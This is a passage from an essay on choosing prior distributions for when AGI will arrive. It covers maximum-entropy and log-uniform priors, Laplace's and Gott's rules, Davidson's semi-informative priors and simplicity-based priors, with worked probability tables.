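| Even over the logarithm, 1 to 1,000 | 32 years | 33% | 33% | 7.8 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Exponential, mean of 30 years | 21 years | 28% | 4% | 6.3 bits | 2.8 bits |

The two entropy columns rank the priors differently. The even spread over years is the least certain of the three when entropy is counted by year, but the most certain when it is counted by doublings of the wait, because half of its probability falls in the last doubling, from 500 to 1,000 years, and another quarter falls between 250 and 500. The log-uniform prior has 2.2 bits less entropy than the even spread when counted by year, but calling it overconfident for that reason requires an argument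 that years are the right unit.

Comparing the priors by their medians can also mislead. The exponential prior has the earliest median, but it assigns a lower probability to AGI arriving in the next decade than the log-uniform prior does. It concentrates probability in the middle decades of this century and leaves little for the distant future.

The log-uniform prior depends on the shortest and longest waits it allows, and its median is the square root of their product. With a maximum of 1,000 years, lowering the minimum from a year to a month brings the median forward from 32 years to 9 and raises the chance of AGI within a decade to 51%. Keeping the one-year minimum and raising the maximum to a million years moves the median to 1,000 years and cuts the chance within a decade to 17%. Without limits the prior is improper, because very short waits and very long waits each have infinite total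 weight.

### When symmetry can fix the measure

Jaynes hoped to find the base measure without relying on personal judgment. If a change to a problem leaves a person's knowledge the same, that person should assign the same probabilities before and after it. A suitable family of such changes is called a *transformation group*, and if the group is rich enough, only one measure stays the same under all of them.

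Assigning probabilities is easy for the top card of a shuffled deck. Swapping the labels of the ace of spades and the two of hearts would not change what we know about the top card, so those two cards must have the same probability. The same is true of every other pair, so each card has probability 1/52.

Years are different because their order carries information. Reversing the order of the next 1,000 years would put today's researchers, data centres and half-finished projects next to the year 3026 instead of 2027, and no forecaster would regard that as the same problem. Arguing for equal weights means ignoring that information.

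Shifting every date by the same amount fails as well. Equal weight per year would be right for someone who had so little idea when the event might happen that adding a century to every date made no difference. But an AGI forecaster knows today's date and roughly what current systems can do. With the present fixed, moving the possible arrival dates a century later changes the question, and moving them a century earlier puts many of them in the past.

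Scale is a more promising candidate. Jaynes imagined two observers timing the same random process with watches that run at different speeds. If neither knows anything about how fast the process is, they should use the same prior, even though every number one of them records is a fixed multiple of the other's. Jaynes worked this out for the rate of the process, and the reasoning carries over to a wait. The probability density f must satisfy

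f(t) = q × f(qt)

for every positive number *q*. Setting *t* to 1 gives f(q) = f(1)/q. The density falls in proportion to the wait, so the log-uniform prior is the only one that qualifies.

Jaynes pointed out that a log-uniform prior is justified only when a change of scale leaves the problem unchanged. For AGI dates, this would require a forecaster to have no idea whether the relevant events take years or millennia. But forecasters know that training a large model takes months, building a data centre takes years, and a research career lasts decades. Knowing that a wait must be positive isn't enough to justify the prior either, because, as Jaynes also noted, some positive quantities call for a different one.

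Jaynes conceded that no practical problem stays the same when its scale changes from the size of an atom to the size of a galaxy. Scale invariance holds only over the range where the forecaster really is ignorant. For AGI, the forecaster has to set both ends of that range from other knowledge, and moving either end can change the median by decades or centuries. The years that have already passed without AGI are also evidence, which the forecaster has to account for separately.

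In the nineteenth century, the mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed that an appeal to ignorance can easily give several answers to the same question. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if the two ends of the chord are random points on the circumference, 1/2 if the chord's distance from the centre is random, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle.

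Jaynes argued that the problem does have a solution if "at random" describes straight lines falling across the circle. The question doesn't specify the circle's exact position, so the answer must not change when the circle moves slightly. Only one distribution of chord lengths meets that requirement, and it gives 1/2. The question of when AGI will arrive leaves nothing comparable unspecified, because it concerns one world at a known moment in its history, and changing the date or the pace of events changes what the forecaster knows. Jaynes limited the method to problems that suggest a definite transformation group, and it is hard to name one for arrival dates.

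### Constraints an AGI forecaster can justify

Jaynes's defenders can reply that a median of 500 or 50,000 years looks silly because the forecaster has left out most of what people know, and that the remedy is to add it. In one of Jaynes's examples, a physicist wants to know where an impurity sits in a crystal, and X-ray experiments have already measured a relevant average over many previous cases. The constraint comes from that measurement, and the base measure comes from the list of possible sites, so both reflect real knowledge.

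This defends Jaynes well but doesn't help Humbali, who wanted the distribution to widen without any new premise. The AGI forecaster also still has to find constraints as solid as the physicist's.

Jaynes accepted only "testable" information, meaning that one can check whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. An example is "at least a 90% chance that the wait exceeds five years". Much of what experts say about AI isn't testable in this sense. Yudkowsky quotes the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Nobody can check a distribution against this remark until someone attaches a number to "surprised". If "surprised" means a 10% chance on each side, the chance of arrival between the two dates is 80%, but the remark doesn't settle how to divide that 80% among the years.

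A mean wait of 30 years is testable, but it is hard to see how anyone could know it. There are no past arrivals of AGI to average, and the mean isn't finite if AGI may never arrive. Fixing the mean at 30 years also nearly rules out a wait of more than three centuries, since the exponential gives that only about one chance in 22,000. Taking the figure from other forecasters doesn't help much, because it could reflect what sounds reasonable to say in public more than anything about AI. Yudkowsky cites a generalisation by Charles Platt that people put strong AI thirty years away no matter when they make the forecast.

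Even a well-founded mean would leave the choice of base measure open. In Jaynes's general solution, a constraint on the mean multiplies the base measure by an exponential factor:

p(t) = m(t) × e^(−λt) / Z

The number λ sets the mean, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. With equal weight per year, a 30-year mean gives the exponential in the table, which has a median of 21 years. With equal weight per doubling, and waits between 1 and 1,000 years, the same mean gives a median of 9 years and a 52% chance of AGI within the next decade. So two forecasters who agree on the constraint and both follow Jaynes's rule can still get medians that differ by more than a factor of two.

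Allowing for doubt about the mean wait can change the whole shape of a maximum-entropy forecast. A reader of the online essay *The Principle of Maximum Entropy* mentions proposals to allow for uncertainty in the averages used as constraints. Suppose a forecaster isn't sure that the mean wait is 30 years, and gives even odds to 10 and 50. Averaging the two exponentials keeps the overall mean at 30, but moves the median from 21 years to 14 and raises the chance of a wait longer than a century from 4% to 7%. The entropy, calculated over years, falls even though the forecaster is less sure of the mean, because the original exponential already had the most entropy possible for a mean of 30.

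Fixing the median avoids some of the problems with fixing the mean, but the forecaster then has to supply the number that the method was supposed to produce. With a median of 25 years and a 1,000-year cut-off, the maximum-entropy distribution also gives 2% to each of the first 25 years and about 0.05% to each year after that. Nobody believes that the chance of AGI drops by a factor of 39 after year 25. Without a cut-off, no maximum-entropy distribution exists.

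### Choosing the measure from knowledge of AI

If neither symmetry nor constraints can determine the base measure, a forecaster has to choose it using knowledge of the world. Some participants in online debates over AGI timelines hold this view, and add that without such knowledge a forecaster cannot form a distribution over dates.

A forecaster might think that AGI is mostly a matter of computing power but have no idea how much is needed, anywhere from today's largest training runs up to ten billion times as much. A log-uniform prior, which gives each tenfold increase equal probability, is then a natural choice. If the largest runs grow tenfold every two years, the ten steps take 20 years, and the prior on computation becomes a uniform prior on dates over those years, with a median of 10 years. If growth slows after the first decade to one tenfold step every ten years, the median stays at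 10 years, but the later half of the probability stretches over the following 50. The shape of the prior on dates therefore depends on facts about chips and budgets, and the forecaster can revise it when those facts change.

Others may reject the starting point. Yudkowsky thinks the arrival date depends on three quantities: the hardware available, the knowledge available, and the hardware needed at a given level of knowledge. The last falls as researchers learn more, so on this view there is no fixed amount of computation over which to spread the probability. Yudkowsky also thinks nobody has a good way to graph the growth of knowledge. This is at least a dispute about AI, so evidence can help settle it, though comparing entropies would not.

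Forecasters who want to assume very little can use fewer facts, but they still need judgement. One framework from Open Philanthropy uses only the inputs to AI research (time, researchers and computing power) and the absence of AGI by the end of 2020. It still requires a prior over how much of each input AGI would take, which the analysis sets by analogy with other cases and by common sense.

A forecaster also cannot measure humility by distance from an improper prior, such as an even spread over all future years. If that spread is cut off at a million years, the log-uniform prior in the table diverges from it by about 12.2 bits and the exponential by about 13.6. As the cut-off rises, both figures grow without limit, while the gap between them stays at 1.4 bits. Every usable forecast is infinitely far from the improper prior, so the gap is little reason to call the log-uniform prior humble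 and the exponential arrogant.

A proper fallback distribution gives a better standard. The forecaster can build one from a few simple facts, before turning to longer and more fragile arguments, and then use it as the base measure. Doubt then does raise entropy relative to that measure, as Humbali assumes, because mixing some of the fallback into a different forecast always reduces the divergence between them. But the forecast's median moves towards the fallback's median, whether that is earlier or later. For example, if the fallback is the log-uniform prior from the table and gets a weight of 20%, a forecaster with a constant hazard rate and a median of 10 years would move to about 11, while one with a median of 60 years would move to about 56.

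## Priors from waiting times and comparable technologies

A forecaster can base a simple fallback distribution over AGI arrival dates on how long people have tried to build AGI without success, or on how long comparable projects took. Either approach can produce a proper distribution without an arbitrary cut-off year, but the probabilities they give for AGI arriving in the next decade can differ by a factor of five.

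### Laplace's rule for a run of failures

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. The same reasoning works for an event that has never happened. Suppose each year of AI research is a trial with the same unknown chance θ of producing AGI, and every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset. The likelihood of *n* failures in a row is (1 − θ)ⁿ, so the posterior density of θ is (n + 1)(1 − θ)ⁿ, where the factor n + 1 makes the total equal one. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of θ under this posterior:

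P(success on the next trial) = ∫ θ (n + 1)(1 − θ)ⁿ dθ = 1/(n + 2).

A forecaster would get the same answer by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and taking the share of successes. Multiplying the chances of failure over the next *m* trials gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), because the terms in between cancel, so the chance of at least one success is m/(n + m + 1).

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) before explaining what was wrong with it. He counted 64 failed years between the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the usual starting date for AI as a field, and the end of 2020. Under the rule, the chance of AGI in the following 16 years was 16/81, or about 20%.

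Before any failures, *n* is zero and the rule gives a 50% chance to the first trial, however long a trial lasts.

| Length of one trial | AGI in the first trial | AGI in the first 10 years | AGI in the next 20 years, after 60 years of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 50% | 99.97% | 25.0% |
| A month | 50% | 99.2% | 25.0% |
| A year | 50% | 91% | 24.7% |
| A decade | 50% | 50% | 22.2% |

Nobody has a reason to think AGI was as likely as not to arrive on the first day of research, or in the first year. After 60 years, though, the choice of unit hardly matters, as the last column shows. Nuño Sempere made this point in the comments under Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021). Davidson agreed, but replied that this is true only once so much time has passed that someone using Laplace's rule would have strongly expected AGI already.

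The problem comes from the uniform prior on θ. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that this prior gives the range from 0 to 0.0001 no more probability than the range from 0.3456 to 0.3457, although many processes succeed only rarely. A research project that takes a century is one example.

### A rule without a unit of time

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, removed the dependence on the unit. Their example is a region that has gone a decade without an earthquake. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial gives a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade, while a colleague who treats it as ten yearly trials gives 11/21, or 52%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 1/2. In general, after *t* years without an event, the limit is

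P(arrival in the next s years) = s/(t + s).

The same formula follows from a prior over the hazard rate, λ. Jaynes's argument from scale gives a prior proportional to 1/λ, but the distribution is still improper after updating on a record with no successes. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one imaginary success, which multiplies the prior by λ and gives every rate equal weight. After *t* years without success, the posterior density is t × e^(−λt). For a given λ, the chance of *s* more years without success is e^(−λs), and averaging this over the posterior gives t/(t + s).

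The imaginary success makes low rates artificially unlikely. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule is too aggressive when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short.

The physicist J. Richard Gott (1993) had derived the formula differently, by assuming that an observer encounters something at a random moment in its lifetime. The fraction of the lifetime already past is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the chance that the future lasts more than *Y* times as long as the past is 1/(Y + 1). With 95% probability, the future lasts between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. For a human species 200,000 years old, that is about 5,100 to 7.8 million more years. For AGI, the "lifetime" is the period of AI research before AGI, and setting *Y* to s/t gives the formula above.

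Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argued that the random-moment assumption doesn't support a prediction from a known age. The fraction of the lifetime already elapsed is uniformly distributed for someone who hasn't yet learned the age. Once they learn the age, their forecast depends on which lifetimes they thought probable beforehand. Someone who meets a 70-year-old doesn't give even odds to another 70 years, because they know how long people live. Caves would use Gott's rule only for things with no identifiable time scale. AGI can't easily meet that condition, since the history of research suggests that ambitious projects take decades.

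*How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (Kierland and Monton, 2005) also criticizes Gott's argument but defends its central claim that, in many circumstances, a longer past makes a longer future more likely. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that this tendency, known as the Lindy effect, can arise from uncertainty about the hazard rate even if the rate itself isn't falling. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to yearly hazards of 10% and 1%, for an average of 5.5%. After twenty years without the event, the probability of the lower rate rises to 87% and the average falls to 2.2%, although the true hazard hasn't changed.

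In a stricter form of the effect, the expected remaining lifetime is always the same multiple of the present age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives that lifetimes must then follow a power law. Gott's rule is an extreme case, with a tail so long that the expected remaining wait is infinite, though the median remaining wait equals the time already elapsed.

### Davidson's four inputs

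Davidson kept Laplace's imaginary observations but let the forecaster choose them. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only a yearly report on the inputs to AI research and on whether AGI exists. This person knows roughly how hard ambitious research tends to be, but nothing about what AI systems can do. To form a forecast, they make four choices:

1. The start of the regime, meaning the date before which failure says little about the chance of success afterwards. Davidson mostly used 1956.
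2. The definition of a trial, such as one calendar year.
3. The first-trial probability *p*, the chance they would have given the first trial before seeing any results.
4. The number of virtual successes *v*, which sets how firmly they hold that opinion.

The *v* virtual successes come with enough virtual failures to make the share of successes equal *p*, for a total of v/p virtual trials. After *n* real failures, the share of successes is v/(v/p + n), so

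P(success on the next trial) = 1/(1/p + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case where *p* is 1/2 and *v* is 1.

Davidson chose *v* by asking how much a run of failures should lower the estimated chance of success. Suppose *p* is 1/100. After 50 failures, the chance for the next trial drops to 1/600 if *v* is 0.1, to 1/150 if *v* is 1 and to 1/105 if *v* is 10. Davidson thought the drop to 1/600 far too large, because 50 failures aren't surprising at odds of 1 in 100. The drop to 1/105 seemed too small for someone initially unsure of the odds. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1, and mostly used 1.

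With one virtual success, the chance of AGI within the next *s* trials takes a simple form:

P(success in the next s trials) = s/(1/p − 1 + n + s).

This is the scale-invariant rule with a longer record of failure, because setting *p* to 1/300 has the same effect as adding 299 failed years before 1956. Gott's rule adds no such years, so the forecaster's only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is the failures already on record.

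### Reference classes

The framework's result depends mostly on *p*. Davidson set *p* using four reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble the event being forecast.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability, per year | Davidson's view of its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
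| Technological changes that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were pursuing in 2020 | Ten such projects should not yield several successes every decade | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Records of how long they stayed open | About 1/170 | Least informative |

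The conservative reading of the first row gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving within a century of sustained effort. It allows for failed projects, which a list of successes omits. The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

He chose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and a best guess of 1/300, though he called all the arguments fairly weak. With a 1956 start and one virtual success, 1/300 gave a 4.2% chance of AGI between 2021 and the end of 2036, and the ends of the range gave 1.5% and 8.9%. Laplace's rule had given 20% on the same record, so most of the drop to 4.2% came from the prior belief that AGI would be hard.

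### Counting researchers or computing power

A calendar year is a poor measure of effort if the field is growing quickly. As an alternative, Davidson counted each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial. He chose *p* so that the forecast would be the same as before if AI had grown at 4.3% a year, a typical pace for research. The number of AI papers had in fact been growing by about 11% a year.

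At 11% growth, 1% increases come about 2.5 times as often as at 4.3%. The 64 years to 2020 then count as roughly 159 typical years of research, and the next 16 as roughly 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, double the calendar-year estimate. Faster growth adds both past failures and future opportunities, but when *p* is low the added failures matter less.

Davidson also tried counting 1% increases in the largest amount of computation anyone had used to develop an AI system. The record in 2020 was about 3 × 10²³ operations, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3. He assumed that computation would become a hundred times cheaper by 2036, and that spending on the largest project would reach either $100 million or $100 billion.

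He set *p* for these trials in several ways, all speculative. In one, a doubling of total research effort was worth about five doublings of computation. In another, the regime began only when a project used 10²¹ operations, roughly what a human brain performs in two weeks, and AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 10⁴¹, an estimate of the computation performed over all of evolution. GPT-3 was fewer than three tenfold increases above that starting point, so there were few failures to count. Averaging the methods gave a 15% chance by 2036.

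### Weights, impossibility and the 2021 results

Davidson combined the versions with a *hyperprior*, a set of starting weights over different rules. Bayes' rule then shifts weight towards the rules under which the absence of AGI was more probable. For example, suppose calendar-year rules with *p* at 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 start with equal weights. By the end of 2020, the weights are 7%, 36% and 56%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4%. If the weights stay equal, it is 9.5%.

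The same update counts heavily against Laplace's rule. Seventy failed years in a row had a probability of 81% if *p* is 1/300, but only 1.4% under Laplace's rule with yearly trials. Someone who gave the two equal weight in 1956 would now give Laplace's rule less than 2%.

Every rule so far implies that AGI will arrive eventually if the trials continue, so Davidson also gave some probability to AGI being impossible. That probability rises with each failure, so a more optimistic starting point can lead to a lower forecast. Suppose the forecaster gives impossibility 20% in 1956 and the remaining 80% to a calendar-year rule with *p* at 1/100. By 2020 impossibility has 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%. Under Laplace's rule, AGI would probably have arrived early if it were possible, so the same years of failure raise impossibility to over 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls below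 2%.

Davidson published these combined results in March 2021:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Starting weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Starting weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on impossibility | 20% | 10% | 10% |
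| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The high case also moved most of the weight to start dates around 2000 or later. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the central distribution gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by about 2044 and a median arrival date after 2100.

### The calculation in December 2026

By the end of 2026, 70 calendar years will count as failures, assuming no existing system meets Davidson's threshold, which also requires AGI to cost no more than a human for the same task. With *p* at 1/300 and one virtual success, the chance of AGI is 1/370 in 2027 and 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6%, by the end of 2036. The scale-invariant rule gives 10/(70 + 10), or 12.5%, for the same period ending in 2036.

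| Rule | AGI in 2027 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2050 | By end of 2100 | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-invariant | 1.4% | 12.5% | 26% | 51% | 70 years |
| First-trial probability 1/100 | 0.6% | 5.6% | 12% | 30% | 169 years |
| First-trial probability 1/300 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 6.1% | 17% | 369 years |
| First-trial probability 1/1000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 6.5% | 1,069 years |

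In the 1/300 case, the yearly chance has barely changed, from 1/364 for 2021 to 1/370 for 2027. The chance by 2036 has dropped from 4.2% to 2.6%, mainly because fewer years remain until then.

Davidson's full mixture gives a higher probability than the calendar-year case alone. He calculated in advance that if AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. By Bayes' rule, the original 8.0% included about 3.6 percentage points for 2021 to 2025. That is a lot for five years in which Davidson himself thought evidence outside the framework made AGI unlikely.

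The choice of fallback rule can determine whether accounting for model uncertainty raises or lowers a forecast. If a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance by 2036 and then puts 20% weight on one of these rules, the forecast rises to 6.5% with the scale-invariant rule but falls to 4.5% with the 1/300 rule. The choice hardly matters for someone who starts at 60%, since the forecast falls to 50.5% with the scale-invariant rule and 48.5% with the 1/300 rule.

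### Objections to counting trials

Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, so it is odd to ask for the probability that the first year would succeed. Davidson instead chooses *p* by considering a longer period. A forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance in the first 20 years can calculate a yearly or monthly *p* from that, and the forecasts will be practically the same either way. A low *p* also makes the start date less important. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the forecast for 2036 from 2.6% to 3.0% when *p* is 1/300, but it raises the scale-invariant forecast from 12.5% to 28%.

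Starting the count in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, would add almost 7,000 failures. Davidson objects that research was far slower then. If each year counts in proportion to the technological progress made in it, the years before 1956 amount to about 139 modern ones, and including them lowers the 2021 forecast of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.1% with *p* at 1/300.

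Sempere objected that people may call AGI "highly ambitious" partly because 65 years of work hadn't produced it, in which case a low *p* counts the same failures twice. Davidson thought the description would have been fair in 1956, since AGI would automate nearly all labour. But he conceded that knowing about the failures might have influenced his range, making it too conservative. The Dartmouth proposal supports Sempere's worry, because its organisers expected ten people to make a significant advance on problems such as language and self-improvement in one summer.

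Another objection, raised in a comment in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, is that the rule assumes independent events, whereas research attempts build on each other and improving technology should make AGI more likely over time. Davidson tested versions in which AGI needs several separate breakthroughs, keeping the chance of success within the first 100 years the same. In these versions, the yearly chance starts very low and overtakes that of the simple model after 25 to 50 years. With *p* at 1/300, the 2021 forecast of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two breakthroughs and to 6.9% with a hundred.

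These changes are small because the forecaster doesn't know how many breakthroughs are left, and after several decades there might be only one. Knowing the number would change the answer a lot. If three unrelated breakthroughs were still missing after 64 years of work on each, even Laplace's rule would have given only a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of achieving all three by 2036.

The framework also can't represent confidence that AGI will arrive by some definite point. In Davidson's basic model, each failure lowers the chance that the next trial will succeed. But if a forecaster is sure that AGI needs between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ operations, and gives each tenfold step the same probability, each failure raises the chance for the next step because fewer steps remain. Davidson used a version of this model that assigned a 20% probability to requirements above 10⁴¹, and it gave a 15% or 29% chance of AGI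 by 2036, depending on spending. Seven decades without AGI can therefore be a reason to raise or lower the hazard rate, depending on whether the forecaster knows of an upper limit on what AGI requires.

Choosing reference classes takes judgement, as Davidson admitted. He thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction, and reviewers suggested other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality. Switching to Laplace's rule or Gott's doesn't avoid this judgement. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. Gott's rule gives it a 50% chance of being gone within another month, and anyone who rejects that answer is relying on a reference class of buildings.

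### Evidence these priors leave out

The most serious objection in 2026 is that these methods ignore what AI systems can already do. Davidson left this out on purpose, to give forecasters a starting point to update. He gave the example of an iPhone whose release date has already been announced as a case where nobody needs a prior of this kind. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term probabilities too high, because existing systems were so far from AGI.

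Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, tried to avoid the problem by forecasting an earlier event. They applied a power law to the date on which researchers would have a clear path to AGI, a stage they compared to an aircraft starting to taxi. If researchers already have a clear path, this distribution no longer applies, and a forecast of the remaining wait should be based on evidence about the path.

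By late 2026, most of the forecasters described at the start thought the omitted evidence pointed to earlier dates. Metaculus users, for instance, gave a general AI system a 75% chance of arriving by October 2036. To get from the calendar-year prior of 2.6% to 75%, forecasters must think the progress so far is about 110 times as probable if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Starting from the scale-invariant prior of 12.5%, they need a ratio of 21.

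A ratio of 110 is large but not absurd. With *p* at 1/300, most of the prior probability lies more than three centuries away, and someone who expected a wait that long would be surprised to find machines already writing software and holding conversations. Even so, a sceptic can fairly ask a forecaster with a median near 2030 which observations supply a factor of that size. The 70 years of failure don't help the forecaster, and they only weakly support the sceptic, because at this *p* they have lowered the yearly chance of AGI by less than a fifth.

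## Simplicity-based priors

Waiting-time rules use only the number of years, researchers or operations so far that have not produced AGI. Someone who also wants to use trends in what AI can do has to weigh infinitely many curves that pass through the same past data and then diverge. A *simplicity prior* gives more probability to curves with shorter descriptions. Computer scientists have an exact version for predicting sequences of data, and a rougher version can supply a fallback distribution for AGI arrival dates.

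### Description length

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares two numbers that are each a thousand digits long. One is all 9s, and "one thousand 9s in a row" describes it completely. The other is random, and its shortest complete description is the number itself.

Description length becomes exact if every description has to be a program for one fixed computer. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it:

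K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Here U is a universal machine, which can run any program. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that most strings have a complexity extremely close to their own length. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of these strings can be compressed by more than ten bits.

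Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, used the lengths of a universal machine's inputs to assign prior probabilities to the sequences it prints. According to the memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff reached this idea of complexity before Kolmogorov did, while trying to explain how people reason from past cases to new ones. In the form that Rathmanner and Hutter use, a hypothesis *h* gets the weight

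w(h) = 2^(−K(h)).

Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit hypothesis starts with 32 times the weight of a 15-bit one. No valid program may be the beginning of another. Without that condition, the 2^L strings of length L would each get weight 2^(−L), so every length would add 1 to the total, making it infinite and the prior improper.

Solomonoff's prior combines Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the data with William of Ockham's famous preference for the simplest. Every hypothesis that a computer can express starts with some weight, but complicated ones start with very little.

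### Why a simplicity prior can learn

Suppose someone gives equal probability to every string of 1,001 bits and then sees a thousand ones. Only two strings still fit, one ending in 1 and the other in 0. They started with equal probability, so the chance that the next bit is a one is still 1/2. No amount of data can change this, because an even spread over strings makes each bit an independent fair coin toss.

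A simplicity prior gives a different answer. "Print ones forever" is a short program. "Print a thousand ones, then a zero" also has to specify the number 1,000, which might take ten more bits. Its weight is then 1/1,024 of the first program's. If we ignore longer programs, the chance of a zero is about 0.1%.

Rathmanner and Hutter also give a limit on the total error for a sequence that follows a fixed rule. The probabilities that the prior gives to the wrong next symbol at each step add up to at most K × ln 2, where K is the complexity of the whole sequence. For a 10-bit rule, the limit is about 7, however long the sequence runs.

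The same problem affects forecasts of AI. Someone who gave equal weight to every possible history of AI capability would learn nothing about the future from seventy years of progress, since all continuations would remain equally probable. To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster must already have given some histories more weight than others.

But this argument doesn't show that a prior should favour programs with fewer bits. Laplace's rule also learns from a thousand ones, and then gives a 1/1,002 chance that the next digit is zero. Its uniform prior on the success rate spreads probability evenly over the number of ones instead of over the strings. Any prior that favours some patterns can learn those patterns. Solomonoff's prior has the advantage of covering every pattern a program can produce.

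### Simple dates and simple laws

A prior that favoured simple dates would be absurd. 2048 is simpler than 2042 in binary, where it is a one followed by eleven zeros, but nothing about AI makes 2048 more likely. The advantage would also disappear in the Hebrew calendar, where most of 2048 falls in the year 5808. Solomonoff's prior has a small version of this problem. It assigns a higher probability to the next digit being zero after exactly 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093 ones, because a million is easier to describe, though both probabilities are tiny.

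For forecasting, the simplicity that is useful is that of the law generating the dates. For example, "Capability doubles every year, and AGI arrives at the sixteenth doubling" is a short law that gives an arrival date of 2042 when counted from the end of 2026.

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 considers three laws. Their description lengths here are invented. Real ones would be longer, but only the differences between the lengths affect the weights.

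- **Constant hazard, 10 bits.** Each year without AGI is followed by a 2% chance of its arrival in the next. This is the optimistic rate from Davidson's reference class of ambitious technologies. The forecaster treats the rate as background knowledge and charges no bits for it.
- **Exponential trend, 11 bits.** Some measure of capability doubles every year, and AGI arrives when it reaches a threshold. The forecaster gives equal probability to each threshold from one doubling to sixteen.
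- **Trend that stalls, 12 bits.** Capability doubles every year until the end of 2030 and every five years after that, with the same sixteen thresholds.

The last row is the average of the three laws' probabilities, weighted in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1.

| Law | Weight | AGI by end of 2030 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2050 | By end of 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 57% | 8% | 18% | 38% | 78% | 2061 |
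| Exponential trend | 29% | 25% | 63% | 100% | 100% | 2034 |
| Trend that stalls | 14% | 25% | 31% | 50% | 100% | 2050 |
| All three | 100% | 15% | 33% | 58% | 87% | 2043 |

The 80% interval for the combined forecast runs from 2029 to 2113, which is wide but far narrower than an even spread over the next thousand years would give.

A forecaster who stops trusting a detailed model of AI progress can fall back on a mixture like this, which drops the details and keeps a few short laws that seemed plausible before anyone built the model. The resulting forecast can still be narrow. If evidence heavily favoured the exponential trend and narrowed the threshold to between three and six doublings, nearly all the probability would fall between 2029 and 2032. If it pointed to thirteen to sixteen doublings instead, the forecast would be just as narrow but ten years later. The width and median therefore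 depend on facts about the trend and the threshold as well as on a preference for short laws.

### Objections to weighing laws by length

Nobody can compute Solomonoff's prior. To know that a program is the shortest one that prints a string, we would have to know whether each shorter program that is still running will ever print it, and no general method can determine this. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that an ideal can still guide practice. For example, searching a chess game to the end would give perfect play, and chess programs do well by searching part of the way. Similarly, file compressors approximate description length, and Leonid Levin's variant of complexity becomes computable by adding a penalty for running time.

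These approximations require data to compress and hypotheses written as formulas. A verbal hypothesis such as "Progress continues until researchers run out of ideas" has no agreed length. In the example, the forecaster can defend ranking the trend law that stalls as the more complex of the two, because it contains the other law plus an extra clause, but the size of the gap between them is a guess.

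A more serious difficulty is that the weights depend on the language used to write the laws. Suppose another forecaster uses one with a built-in command for exponential growth, which shortens each trend law by three bits. The weights become 14% for the constant hazard, 57% for the exponential trend and 29% for the trend that stalls. The median moves from 2043 to 2037, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 rises from 33% to 47%, although the two forecasters agree on every fact.

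These differences are limited because a program written in one language will run in another if we put an interpreter in front of it. Changing language can therefore lengthen a description by at most the length of the interpreter. But even a 20-bit interpreter can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Rathmanner and Hutter recommend "natural" languages with no built-in bias towards strange strings, but concede that nobody has agreed on one and that choosing the most natural language is circular.

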